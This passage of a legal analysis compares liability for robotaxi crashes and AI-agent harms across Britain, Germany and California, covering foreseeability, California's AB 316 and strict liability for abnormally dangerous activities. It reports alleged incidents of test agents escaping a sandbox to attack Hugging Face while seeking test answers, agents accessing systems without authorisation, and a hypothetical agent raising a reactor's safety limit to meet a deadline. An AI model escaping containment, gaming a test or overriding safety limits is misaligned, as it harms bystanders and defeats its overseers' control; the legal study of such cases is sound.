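All three systems rely on people to deal with problems the vehicle cannot handle, and a company can save money by employing fewer of them. In July 2026, a manager whom Tesla had fired sued the company, accusing it of overextending the safety operators who oversee its robotaxis (Campbell, 2026, *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*). This is only an allegation, made by someone in a dispute with the company.

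If a court found it was true, the facts would resemble Uber's move to a single operator per car. If the manager had raised the problem at Tesla before a crash, as Robbie Miller did at Uber, the manager's evidence could also show what the company knew.

The three legal systems would deal differently with overstretched remote staff. British law requires the licensed operator, which is a company, to detect and respond to problems, so the company would be responsible for having too few staff. California's new rules set training and qualification standards for remote staff, but a well-trained person can still have too many cars to watch. Germany's named supervisor is the most exposed, because a court could find that person careless for missing one of four simultaneous alerts. The keeper's insurer would still pay, but the supervisor could become a moral crumple zone if prosecutors did not investigate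 anyone more senior at the company.

### One crash under three laws

Suppose a robotaxi with no one in the driver's seat runs a red light and kills a cyclist. The same company built the car and runs the service. Ten minutes before the crash, the car warned a remote supervisor that one of its cameras was failing, and the supervisor carelessly ignored the warning. Two months earlier, the company had left three similar red-light failures out of a safety report it was required to file.

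| | Great Britain, once the Act is fully in force | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the cyclist's family | The car's insurer, which can then seek the money from whoever was responsible | The keeper's insurer, up to the cap, without proof of fault | The company, if the family proves its claim or the company settles |
| What follows from the red light | Possible penalty, orders to fix the fault and pay redress, and loss of authorisation | No driver to punish, so prosecutors need to find another person at fault | A notice to the company, an investigation and possible limits on its permit |
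| The clearest route to a criminal conviction | The company and responsible individuals, for the missing safety information | The supervisor, if ignoring the warning caused the death | The company, if it meant to mislead federal investigators |

The British penalties are by far the heaviest on these facts. The three missing failures would have revealed a heightened risk of running red lights, so the company and its nominated individual could face the aggravated offence. They would have a defence to it if they proved the company had fixed the fault before the crash. Prosecutors might also consider corporate manslaughter, which is harder to prove.

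In Germany the company is liable as keeper whatever the supervisor did, so the ignored warning matters mainly to the supervisor, who could owe damages for neglecting a duty and might be prosecuted for negligent killing. In California the warning would be more useful to the family, because it is evidence that the company's employee was careless, and the company would have to pay under vicarious liability.

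If the company filed a complete report, the camera gave no warning, and nobody can find a careless employee, prosecutors in all three places would probably have no one to charge. The British and German insurers would still pay, the transport secretary could still penalise the British company for the red light, and Californian police could still issue a notice. The family in California would be in the weakest position, because it would have to prove that the car was defective or that the company had been negligent in some other way.

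## What deployers of general-purpose AI agents should have known

The family of the cyclist killed in California would have to argue about what the robotaxi company should have foreseen. This is fairly manageable with a car, which does one job and can fail at it in a limited number of ways. A general-purpose AI agent can write software, search the internet, send messages and operate other machines. Its deployer usually cannot list everything it might do to finish a task, so an obvious defence to a negligence claim is that nobody could have predicted what the agent did.

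California attacked that defence in advance when it sued OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, on 16 November 2026. The harm in that case was digital, but the state's argument about foreseeability would also apply to many agents that control machinery.

### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Hundreds of agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, for about two and a half days. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to their test and said they had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI was both developer and deployer because it had built the agents and run them.

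The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. California did not sue for negligence. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida had sued for both negligence and strict liability in June, in a separate case about the safety of ChatGPT.

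Foreseeability is still central to California's case. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behaved unpredictably, yet for testing removed safeguards that it includes in its public products. OpenAI also allegedly ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state concludes that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". On this argument, unpredictable behaviour does not excuse OpenAI, because a company that knows its agents are unpredictable has a reason to contain and watch them.

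The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Any incidents after July cannot show what OpenAI should have known in July, so the alleged warning signs in the preceding weeks are better evidence. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a nonprofit made a similar allegation in an earlier suit. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its own safety policy called for. That policy may also count against OpenAI, because a company that writes down a precaution and then skips it will struggle to argue that nobody would have thought of it.

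California wants court orders to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. It also seeks the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. Depending on what the court counts as a violation, the penalties could total $400,000 for 80 incidents or $88 million for the roughly 17,600 hostile actions that Headwaters Wire reports. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order restricting how it tests its models would probably matter more than either sum.

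OpenAI responded publicly that it had investigated openly, published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the company's objection that the suit singles it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". Most of this response concerns what OpenAI did after the attack, so it does not answer the allegation about what the company should have foreseen. The point about other labs could hurt OpenAI, because a problem that every lab has identified is hard to call unforeseeable. American courts also do not treat common practice as a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, the judges held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

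### The boy and the paraffin lamp

The leading British case on unpredictable accidents is *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, which the House of Lords decided in 1963. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore and took a lamp with them. The lamp fell down the hole and caused an explosion that badly burned the younger boy, who was eight.

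The judges held that a foreseeable kind of harm was enough for liability, however it came about. Anyone could have expected a child playing with a paraffin lamp to get burned, even though the explosion itself was unforeseeable. American law reaches similar results by asking whether the harm came from one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless.

The difficulty is deciding how broadly to describe the harm. A year after *Hughes*, the Court of Appeal heard *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, in which a factory worker knocked an asbestos cement cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. The employer could have foreseen a splash, but it won because nobody knew at the time that heat would make the cover react this way. If the judges had described the harm simply as burns from hot liquid, the injured man would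 probably have won.

AI cases will involve the same argument. Every accident would be foreseeable if the description were as broad as "an AI agent does something harmful", and none would be if it included every detail of what the agent did. For the Hugging Face attack, "an agent under test gets into other people's computers" seems about right, because it describes the danger that the test environment was built to prevent.

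A defendant can foresee a risk and still not be negligent if the risk is small enough. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman standing in the road outside the ground. Balls had left the ground only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the club had foreseen the risk but could reasonably ignore it because it was so small. A company that runs thousands of agents day and night will rarely be able to use this defense, because an error with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt becomes likely after enough attempts.

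### Whether published incidents are a warning

Once factories know how the cover in *Doughty* reacts in molten liquid, an employer can no longer claim that such an accident was unforeseeable. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI agents in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They argue that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions mean a deployer now "knows or ought to know" about this kind of harm, and so cannot call it unforeseeable on the ground that agents are unpredictable.

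In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, alleging that the companies know their systems do not consistently do what the companies intend, and that the companies have no reliable way to control them. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

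This argument is strong against the developers, who build the models, investigate the failures and often describe the dangers themselves. It is weaker against a company that buys a finished agent.

An incident puts deployers on notice only if they hear of it before they act. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI has publicly disclosed 27 of its incidents, which leaves more than 50 that OpenAI could have learned from but its customers could not. A customer sued over an accident could fairly reply that the developer had not disclosed the relevant failures. If publishing incidents puts the whole industry on notice, developers have a reason to publish fewer of them, much as the Čelebići test gives commanders a reason not to ask questions.

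California alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from the models it was testing. If so, the attack is direct evidence about unprotected models but only indirect evidence about the products customers can buy. A customer who has read about the attack should ask what protections a product has, but need not assume that the product will behave like the tested models.

Blycha and colleagues go further and say that no responsible director could authorise an agent of this kind without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. They have an interest in this conclusion, since their paper proposes a system for registering agents, limiting their authority and revoking it. The requirement is still sensible for any agent that can cause serious harm, because courts expect more care as the possible harm increases, but it is too strict for an agent that sorts a small firm's invoices.

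They also believe that agents are now used without approval in most organisations, often without the directors' knowledge, and that directors ought to know about it. That expectation is reasonable when the agent drafts emails, and more so when an employee has connected one to the controls of a machine, because a plant has a safety problem, with or without AI, if the people running it don't know what is operating its equipment.

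### From a website to a chemical plant

Suppose a chemical plant lets a general-purpose agent control a reactor's heating overnight and tells it to finish a batch by 6 a.m. A temperature limit is slowing the batch down, so the agent raises the limit. The reactor overheats and scalds a worker.

Published incidents describe agents getting around restrictions to complete tasks, and burns from overheated equipment are among the oldest dangers in the industry. Under *Hughes*, the worker would therefore have a good answer to the claim that nobody could have foreseen the accident, even though the plant manager could not have predicted that the agent would change that particular setting at that time. The worker would still have to show what a careful plant would have done, which is easy here. A careful plant would have put the limit where the agent could not change it, such as in a separate cut-off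 or a mechanical relief valve.

The worker's claim is in one respect easier than a claim over a digital attack. Courts in England and California readily allow negligence claims for bodily injury but restrict those for purely financial loss, the main harm in many computer intrusions.

The Hugging Face attack would be much weaker evidence in the case of the port crane. If the crane's agent lowered a container onto a worker because it mistook them for a shadow, it failed to recognize a person rather than evading a restriction. A deployer could learn almost nothing about how well a camera works in the rain from a break-in by software agents, but could learn a great deal from the four near misses in the crane's log. The attack would be similarly weak evidence in a case about a robot arm that misjudged the weight of an object. Lawyers who cite every AI incident as a warning about every AI system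 will repeat the mistake of describing the harm too broadly.

California comes close to this in its complaint when it says a future loss of control could threaten "any product or service that relies on a computer system or internet connection". That is probably true, and it includes most modern factories, but it is too general for a plant manager to know what to fix.

Revoking an agent's access usually stops a digital attack, but it may not make a physical process safe. When the agent is cut off, a crane may be holding a container over someone's head, and a reactor may need active cooling for hours. A deployer who gives an agent physical control therefore has to plan for what the machine will do after the agent stops, and a court could find the deployer negligent for having only an off switch.

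### A defence that California has abolished

A deployer might admit that it was careless but argue that the agent's independent decision caused the harm. In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce answered a similar argument by comparing an AI with a child. California addressed the deployer's argument directly in AB 316, a 2025 statute that took effect on 1 January 2026. In a lawsuit over harm allegedly caused by AI, the statute bars defendants who developed, modified or used the AI from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously.

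If the port were in Oakland, it could not avoid liability by proving that the agent chose the container and the path without human input. The rule covers the port as the agent's user, the company that built the agent, and any firm that adapted it in between.

But AB 316 does not make any of them liable. The worker's family still has to prove every part of its claim, and the statute expressly preserves other defences and evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The port could therefore still argue that:

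- a snapped cable dropped the container, so the agent's decision made no difference;
- it had tested the agent thoroughly and had no reason to expect an accident of this kind;
- the developer had hidden a fault, and should bear most of the blame.

The second argument is the hardest to separate from the one the legislature banned. Defendants cannot argue that the agent acted on its own, but they may be able to argue that they could not have foreseen how it would act. A judge will have to stop them from presenting the banned argument as one about foreseeability. The rule in *Hughes* helps because it focuses on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, rather than the agent's particular decision.

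AB 316 may mainly affect what defendants say to juries. At a press conference on the OpenAI suit, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejected "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). The statute turns much the same view into a rule of evidence and argument. It prevents defendants from using that excuse, but it doesn't help a victim who cannot prove carelessness or a defect.

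### Treating the agent's acts as the deployer's own

The White House has said it prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but experts doubt that existing US law covers agents that go rogue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for changes that would hold AI companies responsible for the conduct of their systems.

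One way to do this is to treat an agent's acts as its deployer's own. The deployer would then be liable if a person who did the same thing would have been liable, even if the deployer had chosen and supervised the agent carefully. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin defended a similar principle in 2024, arguing that people should not be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human with an AI.

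In the crane case, the victim loses the claim based on vicarious liability when the port replaces its human driver with an AI agent. Attribution is attractive because it would restore that claim without pretending that the agent is an employee or a legal person.

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Blycha and colleagues cite the case as an example of deployer responsibility. The precedent is limited because the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so it did not have to decide whether a careful deployer would also be liable.

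A rule of attribution would also need to specify whether it covers an agent's apparent purpose or only its acts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued a goal over two and a half days, and a person who did that would be a deliberate hacker. If a court attributed that apparent purpose to OpenAI, it would be treating the company as having intended an attack that it says it did not know about. The same problem would arise if an agent in a factory "deliberately" disabled a safety guard and injured someone, because intentional injuries can lead to punitive damages. It would be fairer to attribute only the act and to judge the company's state of mind by what its own people knew.

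Vicarious liability also usually excludes what employees do entirely for their own purposes, and attribution would probably need the same limit. An AI agent has no life outside its work, and the OpenAI agents were apparently trying to do well on the test they had been set, so their conduct would count as part of the job. It is less clear who should be liable for an agent that an outsider has hijacked. A deployer that left the agent easy to hijack would be negligent anyway, but one that took every sensible precaution would have a good argument that the acts were the hijacker's.

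### How careful should a machine be?

Attribution works only if a court can judge whether the agent's conduct was good enough. Courts judge people by what a reasonable person would have done. A machine can be much better than a person at one part of a job and much worse at another, so the result depends on what the court compares it to. The table applies two possible standards to accidents at the port.

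| Accident | Compared with a careful human driver | Compared with a good crane agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent mistakes a worker in a grey raincoat for a tarpaulin | The port is liable, because a human would have recognised the worker | The port is liable only if comparable agents would have recognised the worker |
| A worker steps under a descending container half a second before impact | The port is not liable, because no human could have reacted in time | The port is liable if comparable agents would have stopped |

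The human standard is familiar to juries, and Britain adopted a version of it by requiring self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The standard also protects victims from mistakes that only a machine would make. But it doesn't account for what machines do better, and it gives no guidance on tasks that no human could perform, such as coordinating 200 robots in a warehouse.

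A machine standard would rise as the technology improved. But if every agent on the market is bad at recognising raincoats, none counts as substandard, and the worker's family gets nothing. The family would also need experts to compare the agent with its competitors, which costs far more than asking jurors what they would have done. Ryan Abbott, in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), would start by comparing machines with people, and expects that people may one day be held to the standard of safer machines.

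A court could combine the two standards by requiring the agent to be at least as careful as a competent human and to use any further abilities a good machine has. English law already treats skilled people similarly, requiring a surgeon to show a surgeon's skill and not just ordinary care. This option would be the best for victims, and it is justified where the deployer has replaced a human who would have avoided the accident. It would also be demanding, because a port whose cranes killed far fewer people than human drivers did would still have to pay damages for every death a human would have prevented.

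Even the combined standard leaves some victims without a claim, because an agent can perform as well as a careful human and the best available machine and still kill someone. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Negligence law accepts that result for ordinary activities such as driving. Whether it should for an agent running a chemical reactor depends on how dangerous the activity remains when everyone takes reasonable care.

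## Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

People hurt by an AI agent could claim compensation under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, even if everyone running the agent took reasonable care. The rule goes back to an English case of 1868. Courts have kept it narrow, and it fits some AI agents much better than others.

### A reservoir above a coal mine

John Rylands, a mill owner in Lancashire, hired an engineer and contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and failed to seal them properly. In December 1860 the water burst through the shafts and flooded a coal mine that Thomas Fletcher was working nearby. Rylands had not been careless, because he had chosen competent people and knew nothing about the shafts. Employers are not normally vicariously liable for independent contractors.

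In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held that people who bring something onto their land that is likely to do harm if it escapes must pay for the harm if it does escape, at least if they were using the land in a "non-natural" way. The case was also about delegation. Rylands had taken reasonable care in handing the job to others, but he still had to pay Fletcher for the harm caused by their mistakes.

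English judges have since narrowed the rule. In 1946 the House of Lords rejected a claim by a munitions inspector injured when a shell exploded inside a factory, because nothing had escaped from the site. In 2003 it held that the rule protects only rights in land, which excludes claims for injury or death. The family of the dock worker killed by the port's crane would lose on both points.

### Six factors, then two

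American courts extended the principle to personal injury. Most of them, according to Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, use the test in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement's reasoning is that people who create an abnormal risk for their own purposes should bear its cost, so that the enterprise has to "pay its way". Section 520 lists six factors:

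- **(a)** how high the risk of harm to people or property is;
- **(b)** how severe the harm is likely to be;
- **(c)** whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
- **(d)** how uncommon the activity is;
- **(e)** whether the place is inappropriate for it;
- **(f)** how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

A claimant does not need to establish all six factors, but one alone is not enough. Most courts start with factor (c), whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, because negligence law can deal with an activity that care makes safe. The relevant risk is whatever remains after every reasonable precaution.

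The *Restatement (Third)* reduced the test to two parts in 2010. Under its section 20, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Location and value are no longer separate factors, and common usage now rules out strict liability. An activity can be in common usage even if only one company carries it out. In the official comments' example, electricity supply is in common usage because the wires reach most buildings.

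Under both versions, strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. If a lorry full of dynamite runs over a pedestrian without exploding, the pedestrian has to prove negligence. Somebody who tripped over an armed robot would also have to prove negligence.

### The chemical spill that care could have prevented

In January 1979 the manufacturer American Cyanamid filled a leased railway tank car with 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid, and sent it from Louisiana towards the East Coast. The car leaked in a freight yard in Blue Island, just outside Chicago, and about 3,000 people had to leave their homes. The yard's owner, the Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad, spent $981,022.75 on the clean-up, according to the Northern District of Illinois' decision in *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1987).

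The railway sued Cyanamid, and District Judge Moran ruled that shipping acrylonitrile in bulk through a residential area was abnormally dangerous. He gave most weight to the location. He also thought the activity uncommon because very few people ship the chemical by the tank car, even if those who do ship it almost every day.

Posner (1990), writing for a federal appeals court in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company*, reversed that ruling. *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor* (Sykes, 2007) quotes his reasoning at length. Posner argued that acrylonitrile does not corrode its container, so a well-maintained tank car is very unlikely to leak. Somebody had therefore been careless, whether Cyanamid, one of the railways or the car's owner, and negligence law could deal with that. He distinguished the case from one in Washington State, where a petrol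 tanker had exploded and destroyed any evidence of negligence.

Posner also doubted that anyone could move the danger elsewhere. American railways meet in big cities, and a detour around Chicago might mean a longer journey on worse track. He added that abnormal danger is a property of activities, not substances. A company is therefore not strictly liable merely because it handles something deadly.

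Sykes thinks the result was sensible but has doubts about the Restatement's criteria. He would have preferred a simpler ground, that the railway had accepted the risk by taking part in the same business as Cyanamid. The residents of Blue Island had not accepted that risk, but they were not the ones suing. Similarly, a bystander suing the developer of an AI agent would have a better case for strict liability than a company that bought the agent would have on the same facts.

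Posner's approach would apply negligence rather than strict liability to many AI accidents, including the scalding at the chemical plant, which a separate cut-off would have prevented. But some victims could still argue for strict liability by comparing their case to the tanker explosion. If nobody can reconstruct why an agent acted as it did, the evidence of carelessness may be missing, as it was after the explosion. That argument is stronger if even the developer cannot explain how the system works, and weaker if the deployer kept good logs.

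### How aircraft became ordinary

Posner's model case for strict liability was an 1822 New York case in which the court made a balloonist pay for vegetables that a crowd trampled after he landed in a garden. Even a careful balloonist could not steer reliably, and a crowded city was an unsuitable place to fly.

Lawmakers at first treated aeroplanes in much the same way. A model statute of 1922, which many American states adopted, made aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground, and the first Restatement classed flying as ultrahazardous in 1938. As flying became safer and more familiar, states repealed their statutes and most courts moved to negligence. In 1977 the Restatement (Second) still recommended strict liability for ground damage, but the Washington Supreme Court rejected it in a 1987 case about a plane that had crashed into a man's garage.

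Driverless taxis could follow the same course much faster. If a court held today that they were abnormally dangerous, it might have to change its mind once they had a long safety record.

In Britain, by contrast, the Civil Aviation Act 1982 still lets people on the ground claim for damage caused by an aircraft in flight without proving negligence. There is a good reason for this rule even though British aviation is not unusually dangerous: people on the ground get little from the flight and can do nothing to avoid a crash. A pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi is in a similar position, however safe the taxis become.

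### Tigers, dogs and AI agents

A person who keeps a tiger is liable if it bites a neighbour, however strong the cage was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil uses this example and the example of blasting with dynamite to argue that AI developers should pay for the harm they cause, whatever precautions they took.

At common law, owners of dogs and other domestic animals are strictly liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that the animal had a dangerous tendency unusual for its kind. This rule combines the two approaches to liability, because strict liability depends on what the owner knew or had reason to know, but once it applies, the owner's care makes no difference. Many American states now have statutes that make dog owners liable for a first bite.

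This rule is harsher than superior responsibility. A commander who learns that his soldiers are violent can escape conviction by taking reasonable measures, but an owner who learns that a dog attacks people and muzzles it still has to pay if the muzzle breaks. Under the same rule, the four near misses in the crane's log would count as warnings of a dangerous tendency. If the crane then hit someone in the same way, the port would be strictly liable even if it had put up a fence and slowed the crane down.

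Like the Čelebići test, the rule can let people avoid liability by staying ignorant of a danger. A port that keeps no log may have no reason to know of the danger, so lawmakers would also have to require record-keeping.

It is unclear whether an AI agent should count as wild or domestic. The law classifies animals by species, so a tiger's owner cannot avoid liability by arguing that the tiger was always gentle. Courts could similarly classify AI agents by model, since copies share the same faults. But a software update can suddenly change an agent, so a good record is weaker evidence of safety for an agent than for a dog. A sensible rule would treat a new agent as wild until it had a good record in the job it was doing, and would require a new record after any major update.

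### A taxi, an armed robot and a chemical plant

The table applies both Restatement tests to three cases, and its answers are predictions. The taxi company's cars crash about as often as careful human drivers. The security robot patrols a warehouse at night with a loaded gun and decides by itself whether to shoot. The chemical plant stores toxic gas near houses and lets a general-purpose agent run its processes, with separate safety systems that the agent cannot change.

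| Test | Driverless taxi | Armed security robot | AI agent running a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Second (a):** high risk | Low on each trip | High, because one wrong decision can kill | Low, if the safety systems work |
| **(b):** severe harm | Death, usually of one or a few people | Death, usually of one or a few people | Possibly hundreds of deaths |
| **(c):** risk remains despite care | Some, as with human drivers | Yes, because it can mistake a visitor for an attacker | Depends on the gas and the safety systems |
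| **(d):** uncommon | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| **(e):** wrong place | No | Yes, if lawful visitors can enter | Possibly, because of the houses |
| **(f):** danger outweighs value | No | Probably, because an alarm does much of the job | Probably not |
| **Result under the Second** | Negligence | Probably strict liability | Uncertain |
| **Third, part 1:** highly significant risk despite care | Probably not | Probably | Depends on the gas and the safety systems |
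| **Third, part 2:** not in common usage | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| **Result under the Third** | Negligence | Probably strict liability | Uncertain |

Whether the taxi meets the test of common usage depends on how a court describes the activity. Driving is common, but very few companies operate cars without drivers. If the court counts operators, as Judge Moran did, the activity is uncommon. If it follows the electricity example, driverless taxis become common once they operate throughout a city, even if one company owns them all. The question may not matter much, because cars that are as safe as careful drivers probably do not create a highly significant risk.

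Courts have refused to treat guns as abnormally dangerous, usually because the danger comes from people misusing guns, not from making or selling them. The robot's owner could cite these rulings, but their reasoning does not apply when no other person fires the gun. The owner could also argue that armed guards are fairly common and that negligence law is adequate for them. But replacing a guard with a machine removes the company's vicarious liability, as it did for the port.

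The robot's owner may be liable anyway under an older rule, which bars landowners from using a device to do what they would have no right to do in person. In 1971 the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages against the owners of an empty farmhouse who had rigged a shotgun to fire at anyone who opened a bedroom door. If the robot shot a harmless trespasser, the owner would struggle to distinguish it from the shotgun, except by arguing that the robot was supposed to be able to tell harmless trespassers from dangerous ones.

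Whether the plant is strictly liable depends mainly on its chemicals. Henson cites an Arkansas decision that pumping propane from a truck into a storage tank was abnormally dangerous, and courts have applied the Restatement (Second) to releases of poisonous gas. Posner would ask whether good tanks and valves make a release very unlikely. Neither approach depends on whether a person or an AI agent operates the valves.

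### Danger from the job and danger from delegating it

To see how the AI affects the risk, a court has to compare the agent with careful people doing the same job. Suppose plants of this kind release toxic gas five times per thousand years of operation when people run them. With an agent in charge, the figure might be eight or two.

If storing the gas is itself abnormally dangerous, the company pays for every release, whether a person or an AI agent caused it. The law then needs no special rule for AI. The company also gets a fair reward for delegating well, because an agent that reduces five releases to two saves it the cost of three.

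If storing the gas is not abnormally dangerous, an agent that causes eight releases, where human controllers would cause five, has added three. The company can remove this added danger by keeping the human controllers. A court could call that a reasonable precaution and find the company negligent for abandoning it. Strict liability would be harder to justify for the agent that causes two releases if the only reason for imposing it is that the plant uses AI, because the company would then face a stricter rule for making its plant safer.

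Most of the danger from the armed robot comes from delegating the guarding to an AI. A locked warehouse is not dangerous, and a good human guard can usually tell a lost delivery driver from an armed burglar. Delegating the taxi's driving to an AI replaces accidents caused by human drivers with accidents caused by the AI, and the total may fall.

*Just Strict Liability* offers a reason to make the taxi company pay regardless. It argues that people owe each other a kind of care that a machine cannot give, because a machine does not perceive, understand or act as a human would. Handing the task to a machine therefore fails the victim even when it is reasonable, and the deployer should compensate them. This explains why a death caused by a machine may feel worse than one caused by a tired driver, but it is a less convincing reason to treat the two victims' families differently, since both have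 suffered the same loss.

*Acting with AI* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It considers strict or product liability most suitable when an AI system is a limited tool with a defect. When the system had more authority, the paper would examine how humans and the AI shared the planning. It accepts that strict liability serves victims better when evidence about that interaction is unavailable. Getting this evidence could be a serious problem for bystanders such as the dock worker, who had no part in the interaction, because the port holds most of it.

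### Can negligence reach the decision to delegate?

Weil's main criticism of negligence in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) is that courts examine too little of the defendant's conduct. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, they consider whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to take the same narrow approach to AI, checking whether a company used established safety techniques but not whether it should have built the system at all.

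Ramakrishnan disagrees in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be a failure of care. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. Even in *Bolton v Stone*, Lord Reid said that if cricket could not be played on a ground without substantial risk, it should not be played there at all.

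Both write mainly about developers. For deployers, Ramakrishnan's argument is more convincing. A judge may hesitate to rule that nobody should make chemicals, but whether a careful plant operator would have let a particular agent control a reactor unsupervised is an ordinary question about how to do a job.

### Stretching the doctrine to fit AI

Henson argues that some uses of AI already pass the six-factor test. Her example is a tool that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much patients' care would cost instead of how ill they were. Because hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, it often chose healthier white patients over them. When researchers and the manufacturer added health data to the prediction, the bias fell by 84%. Henson treats the remaining 16% as a risk that reasonable care cannot eliminate.

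The example supports the other side at least as well. If one change to the tool removed most of the harm, Posner would probably say that the manufacturer should have made the change earlier and that negligence law can deal with such harm. The remaining 16% is also only what was left after one attempt.

Common usage is another difficulty, because hospitals and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million Americans a year. Henson replies that people cannot have accepted the risks of a technology if they do not know they are encountering it. For AI, she would remove common usage and location from the test and give more weight to whether anyone can predict the harm. She acknowledges that this would change the law. She would combine strict liability with compulsory insurance modelled on nuclear power, where each operator buys its own cover and all operators contribute, up to a limit,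 if the costs of an accident exceed that cover.

Weil argues that training and deploying the most advanced AI models should count as abnormally dangerous. He thinks this activity is clearly uncommon because it needs so much computing power, so the dispute is about whether it poses a highly significant risk even when done with care. He believes it does. But he concedes that strict liability is "not the likely outcome of a mechanical application of existing doctrine", and that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be a substantial innovation. Weil objected when critics took this to mean that he thought the doctrine very unlikely to fit. In his view, courts that accept that advanced AI could cause human extinction should extend the rule to it, because doing so would serve the rule's purpose even if courts have not applied it that way before.

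This does little for the dock worker's family. A port's crane agent does not threaten humanity, and a court could accept everything Weil believes about advanced models without finding that the crane was abnormally dangerous. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would be more useful to the family. It would make the developer liable if an AI system did something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it, and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended it or could have foreseen it. The family could then claim against the developer when the port had a valid excuse.

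### Objections to the comparison with dynamite

*Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should …*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that advanced AI is unlike blasting or keeping wild animals. Those activities had already hurt people when judges imposed strict liability for them, and everyone agrees that they are dangerous, whereas experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The post adds that the usual comparisons, such as trains and nuclear power, lack AI's autonomy.

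The point about catastrophe is fair, but it does not apply to machines that have already killed people. A robot with a gun is clearly dangerous, and seeing this requires no theory about future AI. The point about autonomy is weaker still, because a tiger's autonomy is much of the reason its owner is liable for the harm it causes.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) contrasts AI with dynamite, which is highly dangerous but causes harm within predictable limits. An AI agent's unpredictability could support strict liability, because care is less likely to make an agent safe if nobody can predict what it will do. But the Restatement (Third) requires a foreseeable risk, and a defendant could argue that an unpredictable one does not qualify. That argument is harder to make when the agent controls a machine, because the machine's physical capabilities limit the kinds of harm it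 can cause. An agent operating a crane may move it at the wrong time for reasons nobody understands, but the danger is still that the crane will drop or swing a heavy load.

Some opponents compare AI with electricity instead. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI as a platform technology, and notes that American law largely protects the providers of such technologies when other people misuse them. Even if the comparison holds for developers, it does not protect the port, because a factory is responsible for what it does with its electricity.

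### A rule for obvious malfunctions

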